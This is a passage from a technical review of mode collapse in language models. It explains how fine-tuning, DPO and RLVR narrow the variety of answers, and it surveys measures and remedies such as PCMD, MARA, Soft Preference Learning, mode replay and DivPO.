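The formula contains nothing about which correct answer appears. Even a count of the different correct answers can mislead, because a model that is right more often has more chances to show a rare one. A mode with share q turns up at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − Pq)^k, and adding this over the modes gives the expected count. Here is an invented model before and after training:

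| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt is correct | 20% | 100% |
| Shares of the correct answers | 50, 30 and 20% | 95, 4 and 1% |
| pass@8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Expected number of different correct answers in eight attempts | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| PCMD | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On every row but the last, a developer would see improvement or nothing to worry about.

PCMD has limitations too. It needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so hard problems that a model solves only after training are missing from the earlier average. This can make the averages before and after training hard to compare. PCMD also ignores quality; d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that an extra solution might pass the checker and still be risky or expensive to use.

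### Accurate models with a favourite solution

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested how RLVR affects variety by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on each of the five puzzles. They used three versions of RLVR, including GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and repeated each combination of puzzle and version five times. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The biggest change was in the divisor puzzle. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

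They also tested seven leading models of mid-2026, asking each for eight answers to every problem at the first three difficulty levels. The models solved about 99 per cent of the problems, but their average PCMD was only 0.23. Among the models with under two billion parameters, the one with the most varied answers had a PCMD of 0.57 but solved only 27 per cent. On the results that allow all seven to be compared, the effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

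GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. It gave 1,024 answers to the hardest graph-colouring problems in this test, all of them valid. Two of its answers to the same problem matched 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent if it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings.

Asking more often helped less than one might hope. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 32 problems of each kind at each level and collected 512 answers to every one, nearly a quarter of a million in all:

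| Puzzle | Different correct solutions found in 512 attempts (average, by level) | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1.7 to 2.6 | at least 4 on the easiest level |
| Solving equations | 1.0 to 1.9 | at least 5 |
| Divisor functions | 1.3 to 3.8 | 222 to 355 on average |
| Meal planning | 4.9 to 6.9 | 16 to 17 on average |

The last 256 attempts still added about 0.6 to 0.7 of a solution for meals, but practically none for equations on the two harder levels.

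These results show how concentrated the commercial models' answers are, but not that RLVR caused this, because nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the models before post-training. Some of the repetition on the equation puzzle came from guidance in the prompt about how to solve it. When the researchers removed that guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol produced, on average, almost one more distinct solution in every eight correct answers.

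The models also don't all favour the same solutions. The researchers combined four answers from one model with four from another and compared the mixture with eight answers from a single model. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixture contained more distinct solutions than the two models' own sets of eight did on average. The gain was modest, between 0.12 and 0.27 of a solution.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

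The puzzles have exact modes, but few people ask chatbots for puzzles. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on a much wider range of tasks. They could follow it through post-training because the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models at every stage, along with the data. They tested 13 checkpoints with seven billion parameters each, including the base model and three lines of models trained from it.

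- **Think** reasons before it answers. Developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, then used DPO and finally RLVR.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its training started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to RLVR, with separate versions for mathematics, programming, following instructions and a general mixture.

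The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, reasoning, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and the researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed any reasoning text and calculated the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

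| | Fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost 45 to 80 per cent of the base model's variety, depending on the task, as soon as developers fine-tuned it. Instruct started from that narrowed checkpoint. Its own fine-tuning restored some of the variety, but DPO then removed it again, and the two models ended up with similar levels of variety.

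RL-Zero's 93 per cent does not necessarily contradict the ModeBench result, in which RLVR narrowed almost everything, because the studies measured different things. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained on one kind of puzzle for eight passes and tested the model on the same kind, counting only correct solutions. Most of the Olmo tasks had little to do with what the RL-Zero models were rewarded for, and the distances include wrong answers. The programming version of RL-Zero lost about 12 per cent of the base model's variety on average, and the instruction-following version about 1 per cent.

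#### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distances both between all 16 answers and between only the correct ones. If both shrink, training has made the correct answers less varied as well as removing incorrect ones.

The share of the loss that the paper attributes to narrowing among correct answers differed greatly by task. It was 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a required format, and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics. It was 38 per cent on MBPP and under 10 per cent on HumanEval, both sets of programming problems. These shares are rough. The distances the paper lists for the final Think model imply about 70 per cent for mathematics and 65 per cent for MBPP. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the problems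 even with 16 attempts, so there were few correct programs to compare with.

Story writing has no set of correct answers, so an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the stories instead. The effective number of modes was 6.9 for the base model's 16 stories and 2.6 for Think and Instruct. This measure is calculated here from embedding distances rather than counts, but it is interpreted the same way. Yet the judge chose both trained models' stories over the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons. RL-Zero kept all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons, as expected of a model that was never rewarded for stories.

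Someone who wants one story is therefore much better off with the trained models, at least by this judge's taste. The drawback appears only when someone reads many of their stories.

#### What the comparison shows about training data

To test whether the reasoning step had narrowed Think's answers, Karouzos and colleagues switched it off by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93 to 75 per cent, and variety did not recover. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, though they name story writing as an exception because variety rose slightly there. Their figures for the three summarisation tasks also fit the conclusion less well, because variety roughly doubled without the reasoning, although the summaries got worse.

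Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages, so the methods alone can't explain the timing. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the data. Two teacher models write in a limited range of ways, and a model trained to imitate two million of their answers inherits that range. Think's outputs already had little variety when DPO began. The researchers advise developers who care about variety to draw training examples from many different models.

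It's a plausible account, but the comparison can't establish it. Developers built Think and Instruct as products, so the two differ in several respects. Instruct had an additional round of fine-tuning, its examples left out reasoning traces, and its preference pairs were different. Any of these could have affected the result. Karouzos and colleagues write in places that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data, but elsewhere they describe the collapse as determined by the data, a stronger claim than one family of models at one size can support. A direct test, which they leave to future work, would start from one base model and fine-tune one copy on examples from two teachers and another on the same number of examples from ten, keeping everything else the same.

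Even on their interpretation, the data affected when variety disappeared more than how much remained, since the two lines finished with 38 and 34 per cent.

### The same river from 25 models

Jiang and colleagues measured repetition using 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model and measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. For 79 per cent of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8.

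For comparison, they paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that this gap exaggerates the repetition, because random pairs usually answer different questions. Two people writing about time would also score above 0.2 just because they share a topic. A better baseline would be 50 people's answers to the same prompt.

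A sampling method designed for variety, run at a temperature of two, produced fewer near-copies, but 61 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as alike. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a set of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word, though they come from the same company and are hardly independent.

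Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors for time from 25 models on a two-dimensional map. The answers formed two visible groups, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. The map shows that users can't reliably avoid the river metaphor by switching to another company's model. It doesn't prove that the collection contains only two metaphors, because reducing embeddings to two dimensions can hide smaller differences.

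This overlap is compatible with the puzzle result, where mixing two models gave a small gain in solutions, because models can share their most common answer and still differ in their other answers. Jiang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because the companies don't publish their training data. They mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possibilities.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

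In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, for a story using five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". They ran each prompt 1,000 times on each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 per cent contained the word "lighthouse" and 27 per cent had a character called Elias. At least one of eleven words, mostly names and old-fashioned occupations, appeared in 88 per cent of the stories. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". This repeated pattern is distinctive enough to look up in training data.

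The models' frequent use of "Elias" can't come directly from human fiction. In a collection of 2,700 recent novels, the name appears 2.7 times per million words, about 900 times less often than in the models' stories. The web text used to train Olmo 3 has similarly low rates.

The post-training data comes closer to the models' output, but "Elias" still appears only 53 times per million words in its 78,958 stories, compared with 2,428 per million in the output. Only 3,053 of the stories, about 4 per cent, contain any of the eleven words, and that count overstates the number of lighthouse stories because the list includes "baker" and "mayor". The words were more common in the later stages, appearing in 3 per cent of the fine-tuning stories, 8 per cent of the preferred answers used for DPO, and 11 per cent of the stories used for reinforcement learning.

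A model that reproduced the proportions in its data would therefore write mostly about other things. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, and some of it is crude or sexual. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which would leave the lighthouse as one of the few safe places to set a story. They haven't tested this, and no one has removed the 3,053 stories and retrained the model to see whether Elias disappears. The search located the pattern in one model's data and showed that frequency alone doesn't explain it.

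### Models can also be too varied

The definitions so far treat mode collapse as a loss of variety relative to some earlier or ideal state. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares a model with the population it is supposed to imitate. It divides the probability that two of the model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of one means that the model varies as much as people do. A ratio above one means that it has collapsed, and a ratio below one means that it is over-dispersed, or varies more than people do.

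If 50 per cent of people asked to name a Spanish-speaking country say Spain, 30 per cent say Mexico and 20 per cent say Peru, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.38. For a model that gives these answers 95, 4 and 1 per cent of the time, two answers match with probability 0.90, so the ratio of the model's figure to the human one is 2.4. A model that names each country a third of the time has a ratio of 0.88, so its answers are slightly too varied compared with people's.

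Skobelev and colleagues tested four small, open, instruction-tuned models. On opinion surveys, where the model had to answer as a member of a given demographic group, three of the four showed mode collapse, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, two models' programs were less varied than those people had submitted, and the other two models' programs were more varied.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on people's answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio came within 10 per cent of one. The programming ratios also moved towards one, whether they had started above or below it. With few examples, however, the model that had started closest to the human level on the surveys became much more repetitive, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, and recovered only as the number of examples grew.

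They also prove that this kind of training must work eventually. Let C be the chance of a match. Then

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL

where KL measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the true proportions would. If fine-tuning brings KL down to 0.01, the two chances can't differ by more than 0.1. So learning from examples has no built-in tendency to collapse, provided that the examples are plentiful and represent the people concerned.

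That condition is hard to meet. The Think model had millions of examples, but they came from two other models, so matching them more closely wouldn't have made it as varied as people. A model can also have the right ratio but give the wrong answers. In the example above, a model that gave Peru 50 per cent, Spain 30 and Mexico 20 would have a perfect ratio of one. And for many tasks, nobody wants a model to match people. A model should count the divisors of 196 correctly even if a third of the public miscounts them.

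### When the narrower model is better

Variety among attempts is useful when there is a way to choose between them. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. This raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. Weaker models have more to gain from this kind of voting, but variety matters too. Two of the Olmo models each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. Voting added 15 points for the one with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and 7 for the other.

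Still, Think's first attempt at a GSM8K problem was right more often than the base model's majority vote. A developer choosing between the two models for mathematics would pick Think despite its less varied outputs, and the story judge would also pick Think.

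## Why optimising a reward narrows the answers, and what prevents it

Like learning from example answers, training on preferences or rewards can reduce the variety of a model's answers, as DPO did in Olmo 3 Instruct and RLVR did on the ModeBench puzzles. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most come with a remedy for the supposed cause.

### The distribution that training aims for

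Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact best result, which a developer can write down before training begins. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and R(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

average of R(y) − β × KL(π, ref)

where KL(π, ref) is the average of ln(π(y) / ref(y)), and both averages run over the trained model's own answers. Now define a target distribution:

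target(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the first formula turns the quantity to maximise into

β × ln Z − β × KL(π, target)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best possible model gives every answer its target probability.

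GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this known result to ask whether a perfectly trained model would give varied answers. They divide the target probability of one answer by that of another, which removes Z:

target(A) / target(B) = (ref(A) / ref(B)) × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

So the relative probability of two answers depends on how often the reference model gave each one and on the difference between their rewards divided by beta.

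### Small gaps become huge ratios

Suppose the reference model is as likely to compare time to a river as to a landlord, and the reward model scores the river 0.1 higher. At a beta of 0.1, the target contains 2.7 river metaphors for every landlord metaphor. At 0.01, it contains about 22,000. At 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the ratio is above 10^43. Even the 0.04 gap between the two replies about lending money produces a ratio of 55 to one at a beta of 0.01.

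A larger beta reduces these ratios. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, it spread probability over more of the high-reward answers but also left more probability on low-reward ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it shows only that no answer's probability falls to zero, so it would still hold if a landlord metaphor appeared only once in 22,000 replies.

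Training usually stops well short of the target, so these ratios show the direction of change but don't predict how often a released model will mention landlords.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's habits

A program that checks countries against a list gives Spain, Mexico and Peru the same reward of one. Because their rewards don't differ, the exponential in the ratio equals one, and the target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. If the reference model's correct answers are 60 per cent Spain, 25 per cent Mexico and 15 per cent Peru, the target's correct answers have the same split, whatever the value of beta.

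GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want all high-reward answers to have high probability. But the model's distribution over those answers is no narrower than it was before training. Equal rewards explain why RLVR doesn't even out a lopsided model, but not why it makes one more lopsided.

The formula also suggests a remedy. Two answers have the same target probability when the rarer one earns an extra reward of β × ln(ref(common) / ref(rare)). Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, pays this bonus in three steps:

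1. Pick out the answers in each batch whose reward is above a threshold.
2. Choose as the anchor the one that the reference model finds most probable.
3. Give each of the other good answers the anchor's reward plus its bonus.

With Spain as the anchor and a beta of 0.1, the rewards become 1.00 for Spain, 1.09 for Mexico and 1.14 for Peru, and the target distribution gives each country a third of the probability. MARA also removes the effect of small differences between the original rewards of answers above the threshold, because it calculates their new rewards from the anchor's.

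In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2 at random. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often and still followed the required format.

The second test used chat requests and a reward model. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B in several ways, including GRPO and RLOO, a similar method on which they built MARA:

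| | Quality score from a separate reward model | Variety of wording | Variety by embeddings | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 4.6 |

MARA did not visibly reduce quality here. The table only partly supports the claim, on the project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), that MARA improves diversity just as the theory predicts. Variety of wording rose, but variety measured by embeddings stayed below the untrained model's level. The rise in distinct answers from 4.0 to 4.6 is about two standard errors.

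A likely reason is that MARA treats every different text as a different answer. If the model can word the river comparison in a thousand ways and the landlord comparison in ten, giving each text the same probability gives the landlord comparison only about 1 per cent of the total. The numbers 1 and 2 can hardly be worded differently, so giving each text the same probability also evens out the modes.

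GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a model that proposes drug molecules. With MARA, the model generated slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules, 6,834 against 6,569 in one task, but broader measures of structural variety didn't improve.

### Turning the penalty round

KL isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. In the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. This makes forward KL seem like an obvious remedy for mode collapse.

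GX-Chen and colleagues object that a language model isn't restricted to one bell curve. It is flexible enough to match both humps under either measure, so what matters is where the target puts the humps. With a forward penalty the target becomes

target(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ (lambda) is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep the reference model's proportions, exactly as before.

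When the rewards are unequal, the formula gives milder ratios than reverse KL does. For the river and the landlord, with an even reference model and a reward gap of 0.1, the ratio at a beta of 0.01 is 20 to one, compared with 22,000 to one under reverse KL. The river still gets 95 per cent of the answers, though, and at a beta of 0.001 it gets 99.5 per cent.

Others put more weight on the choice of measure. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call it a neglected way to keep RLVR models' answers varied. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, describe reverse KL as the root cause of collapse. To remedy it, they use rewards to calculate a target share for each answer in a sampled group, then train the model to match those shares, rather than adding a forward penalty towards the reference model. Answers with equal rewards get equal shares, so the method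 raises the probability of the less likely ones. Like MARA, it changes the model's training target.

They tested it on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, which have many valid solutions but few near-optimal ones. Solution quality averaged 43.9 per cent of a near-optimal baseline, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO. This suggests that the model explored more, but quality scores don't directly measure how varied its solutions were. The method also counts each sampled text separately, so five wordings of the same route would get five shares.

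### How 60 per cent becomes 98

Small reward gaps can come from accidents of training or from real disagreement among raters. When raters disagree, training turns a modest majority preference for one answer into a model that gives that answer almost every time.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 per cent preference for reply A over reply B means a score gap of 0.405. Dividing that gap by a beta of 0.1 gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) gives odds of about 58 to 1. If the reference model is equally likely to write either reply, the optimally trained model writes A rather than B about 98 per cent of the time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, in general, RLHF and DPO raise the odds among raters to the power 1/beta. They put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1.

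| Raters who prefer A | How often the model writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

The same thing happens when raters have no strong preference between answers. One of two synonyms may still get 55 per cent of the votes, and the trained model will then hardly ever use the other.

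At a beta of one, the model would reproduce the raters' split, but such a strong penalty would also keep it close to the reference model in every other way. Slocum and colleagues point out that the penalty does two jobs. KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy. Cross-entropy is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds improbable, and entropy is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own setting: beta for the first and alpha for the second. The target becomes

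target(y) = ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(R(y) / α) / Z

Ordinary RLHF is the case where alpha equals beta. In the example, keeping beta at 0.1 and raising alpha to 0.2 lowers the majority reply's share from 98 to 88 per cent. Raising alpha to 1 lowers it to 60 per cent, which matches the raters.

Soft Preference Learning works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, so a long answer will probably contain a bad one. Soft Preference Learning adjusts the probability of each complete answer, and an answer with a nonsense word stays improbable. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a model trained with DPO kept writing about Dr. Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced other names, but also strings of broken words and code. A model trained with Soft Preference Learning, with alpha at twice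 beta, varied the names and family relationships and still wrote coherent sentences.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's preference data and compared how different methods traded off quality against variety, using three measures of each. Their method did better than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations of measures, and better than every sampling technique they tried in six of the nine. The measures of variety included embedding distance and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how far the answers differed in logic and content, so the gains weren't confined to wording, even though entropy counts rewordings of the same answer as different.

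Quality still fell as variety rose. Plain DPO was best on easy and medium mathematics problems, and the more varied models did better only on hard problems when they were allowed many attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

The best results came from settings between ordinary DPO and a proportional split. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be responsible. In the dataset they used, raters disagree about 37 per cent of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Amplifying the majority corrects votes cast by mistake, but if 40 per cent of raters really think that lending the brother money is reckless, it removes their advice. A developer therefore needs to know why raters disagree before setting alpha.

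### The loop that picks a winner

If correct answers all earn the same reward, the target distribution keeps the reference model's proportions among them. Yet in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, nearly every run ended with a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training, but not all did. The target can't explain that, so the cause must lie in how training moves the model towards it.

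In RLVR, a model learns only from the answers it draws. In the simplest version, every answer has its own adjustable score, and the model draws each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The average update to an answer's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

Suppose a model names Spain 50 per cent of the time, Peru 10 per cent and Brazil, which is wrong, 40 per cent. The average reward is 0.6. Spain's score rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 units and Peru's by only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Both answers earned the same reward, but the model drew Spain five times as often. Following these updates gives:

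| | Spain | Peru | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| When a tenth of the answers are wrong | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| When a hundredth are wrong | 96% | 3% | 1% |

If training had only removed Brazil, the split would have ended at about 83 to 17. Instead, Peru became rarer even though it was right and received the full reward every time. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so training will proceed differently, but the feedback is the same.

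D'Aliberti and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that training updates favour concentration on one correct answer even though a reward of one or zero does not. A model that always says Spain earns the same reward as one that divides its answers evenly among the correct answers. But during training, whichever correct answer has a small early lead is sampled more often and therefore reinforced more often. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference proportions, but only weakly when its weight, beta, is small, and many teams that train reasoning models leave the penalty out.

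Recovery then becomes difficult, because once Peru is down to 1 per cent, a group of 16 answers has only a 15 per cent chance of including it. D'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of being drawn and its average effect on the update approach zero. A similar loop can affect preference training. Yurong Chen (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, reports that skewed sampling from the model being trained can concentrate its answers too much.

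One way to break the loop is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, call this inverse probability scaling. At the start of the example, Spain would earn 2 and Peru 10, which exactly offsets Spain being drawn five times as often. They argue that scaling removes the pressure to collapse, whereas a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. To scale by mode, however, a developer has to know how often the model gives each answer, however it is worded, which is easy for a list of countries but hard for metaphors.

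#### Practising every known solution equally

D'Aliberti and colleagues leave the rewards alone and add a memory. The first time the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, the software stores that answer. It ignores later copies of the same solution. At intervals, training returns to the stored answers and makes each of them more probable, with equal weight. For a problem with m stored solutions, the added loss is

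−(1/m) × (sum, over the stored answers, of ln π(answer) / length of the answer)

The model therefore practises a solution it found once as much as one it found a thousand times. The researchers call the method mode replay, and they call the version that adds it to MaxRL, another RLVR method, Re:Max.

On the easiest puzzles, a model with half a billion parameters had a 90 per cent higher pass@8 score and 1.9 times the effective number of modes when trained with Re:Max instead of Dr. GRPO. Re:Max both adds replay and replaces Dr. GRPO with MaxRL, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of replay. On the second level of graph colouring, adding replay alone raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 with MaxRL.

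Weighting the remembered solutions equally matters, as well as remembering them. When the researchers instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, the model recovered about 0.6 fewer colourings per problem, and pass@8 was 6.6 points lower. Averaged over all five kinds of puzzle, though, the two weightings produced equally accurate models.

Mode replay did not reduce accuracy in these tests, probably because a stored success also helps on problems that the model would otherwise fail. It does require an extra training update using up to 16 stored answers per problem. The varied solutions were also useful when the researchers changed a puzzle after the model had answered, for instance by removing an ingredient from a meal plan. Models trained with replay were then more likely to have another answer that still worked.

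A strong KL penalty is the obvious alternative to replay. It keeps the model close to the reference model it started from, so it can't preserve more variety than that model has. On average over three kinds of puzzle, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety reduced accuracy. The penalty did better on the divisor functions and on meal planning, where the starting model already gave a broad range of answers. Replay is limited to solutions that the model finds.

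Replay also depends on the program's rule for recognising a new solution, which made a large difference on the harder divisor puzzles. For metaphors, someone would have to decide whether a stream counts as new when the memory already contains a river. If it does, the model will practise many variations of the same metaphor.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

The explanations so far take the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the narrowing begins earlier, because people judging answers favour text that feels familiar. They call this preference typicality bias, and cite psychological findings that people like things more after seeing them often and that text seems truer when it is easy to process.

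To test for it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, then calculated how probable each answer was under a base model. The reward in their analysis is

R(y) = true quality + a × ln ref(y)

where a positive value of a means that typical text earns extra. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

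Putting this reward into the target formula gives

target(y) = ref(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(true quality / β) / Z

Among equally good answers, the reference model's preferences now grow stronger instead of only persisting. If a and beta are both 0.1, the exponent is two, which has the same effect as halving the temperature and raises Spain's share from 60 to about 81 per cent. The measured values of a can't be converted directly into an exponent, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

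The test shows that raters prefer more predictable text, but it doesn't establish that predictability is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, grammar or organisation, and a base model trained on much edited prose may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Some of the measured bias could therefore reflect good judgement. Helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer are also only indirect evidence of how people choose between metaphors. To the extent that the bias is real, it would persist even with a perfectly estimated reward or more preference data, as Skobelev and colleagues note.

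#### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* changes the prompt, without any training. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, and software can then pick one. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it repeats the same joke whenever it is asked for just one. In the paper's example, five separate requests all produced the joke about the coffee that got mugged. Asking for five jokes at once gives variety because even the most typical list has to contain different jokes.

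In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking directly, and people's ratings rose by 25.7 per cent. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and more capable models gained more. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, although quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

The prompt clearly helps, but later work disputes why. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the effect to instruction tuning, which leaves a model able to describe a distribution of answers but unable to sample from it one answer at a time. If so, asking for a list of answers would help even if raters did not prefer familiar text, so the prompt's success is weak evidence for typicality bias.

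Asking for probabilities may not help much either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with plainly asking for all the answers to simple questions. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93 per cent of the known answers with the plain request and 78 per cent with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87 per cent and raised Llama's to 94.

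Users also cannot assume that the stated probabilities are accurate. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) finds that the probabilities GPT-4.1-mini states are overconfident and less accurate than those obtained by sampling it repeatedly. For the newer GPT-5.4-nano, the stated probabilities were better calibrated than the sampled ones. Software that picks an answer from the list could ignore the probabilities and choose at random.

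With this method, the model itself determines which answers count as different, by avoiding repetition within each list. It doesn't have to avoid repetition between lists, so two people who ask for five metaphors may get much the same five.

### Paying for variety directly

Some methods make variety part of the training goal without relying on any one explanation of why it disappears. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how developers choose the pairs for DPO. Normally the highest-scoring answer in a pool is the preferred one and the lowest-scoring is the rejected one. The paper's method, DivPO, instead uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most ordinary of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. If a pool contains several good river metaphors and one good landlord metaphor, the landlord metaphor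 becomes the preferred answer even if a river metaphor scored slightly higher.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for random characters with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It named more than a tenth of them Astrid. After ordinary DPO on answers it wrote during training, the average share of unique details among its valid answers was 8.5 per cent. With DivPO the share was 54.1 per cent, and a reward model rated the two sets of answers about equally.

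Quality fell a little more when the model listed five words for a story with a given title, a task with no program to check the format. At one setting, DivPO's lists were 74.6 per cent more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4 per cent lower. Developers can adjust the balance between variety and quality by changing how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

The gain in vocabulary depended heavily on how the method identified unusual answers. Compared with the original model, the number of different words rose by 35 per cent when the method favoured answers to which the model gave a low probability, by 16 per cent when it favoured rare words, and by 2 per cent when an LLM judge decided which answers were unusual. The judge may still have chosen well, because it might have favoured new ideas, which a count of different words can miss.

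*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains one model to play six numbered roles. The instruction for each role gives only its number ("You are role 1"), and the model learns what to do with it. All six roles answer the same request. Each answer earns a reward for quality and, if it passes a quality threshold, another for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. The threshold depends on a reward model's scores for the original model's answers to that request. Without a role number, the model gives a single answer as usual.

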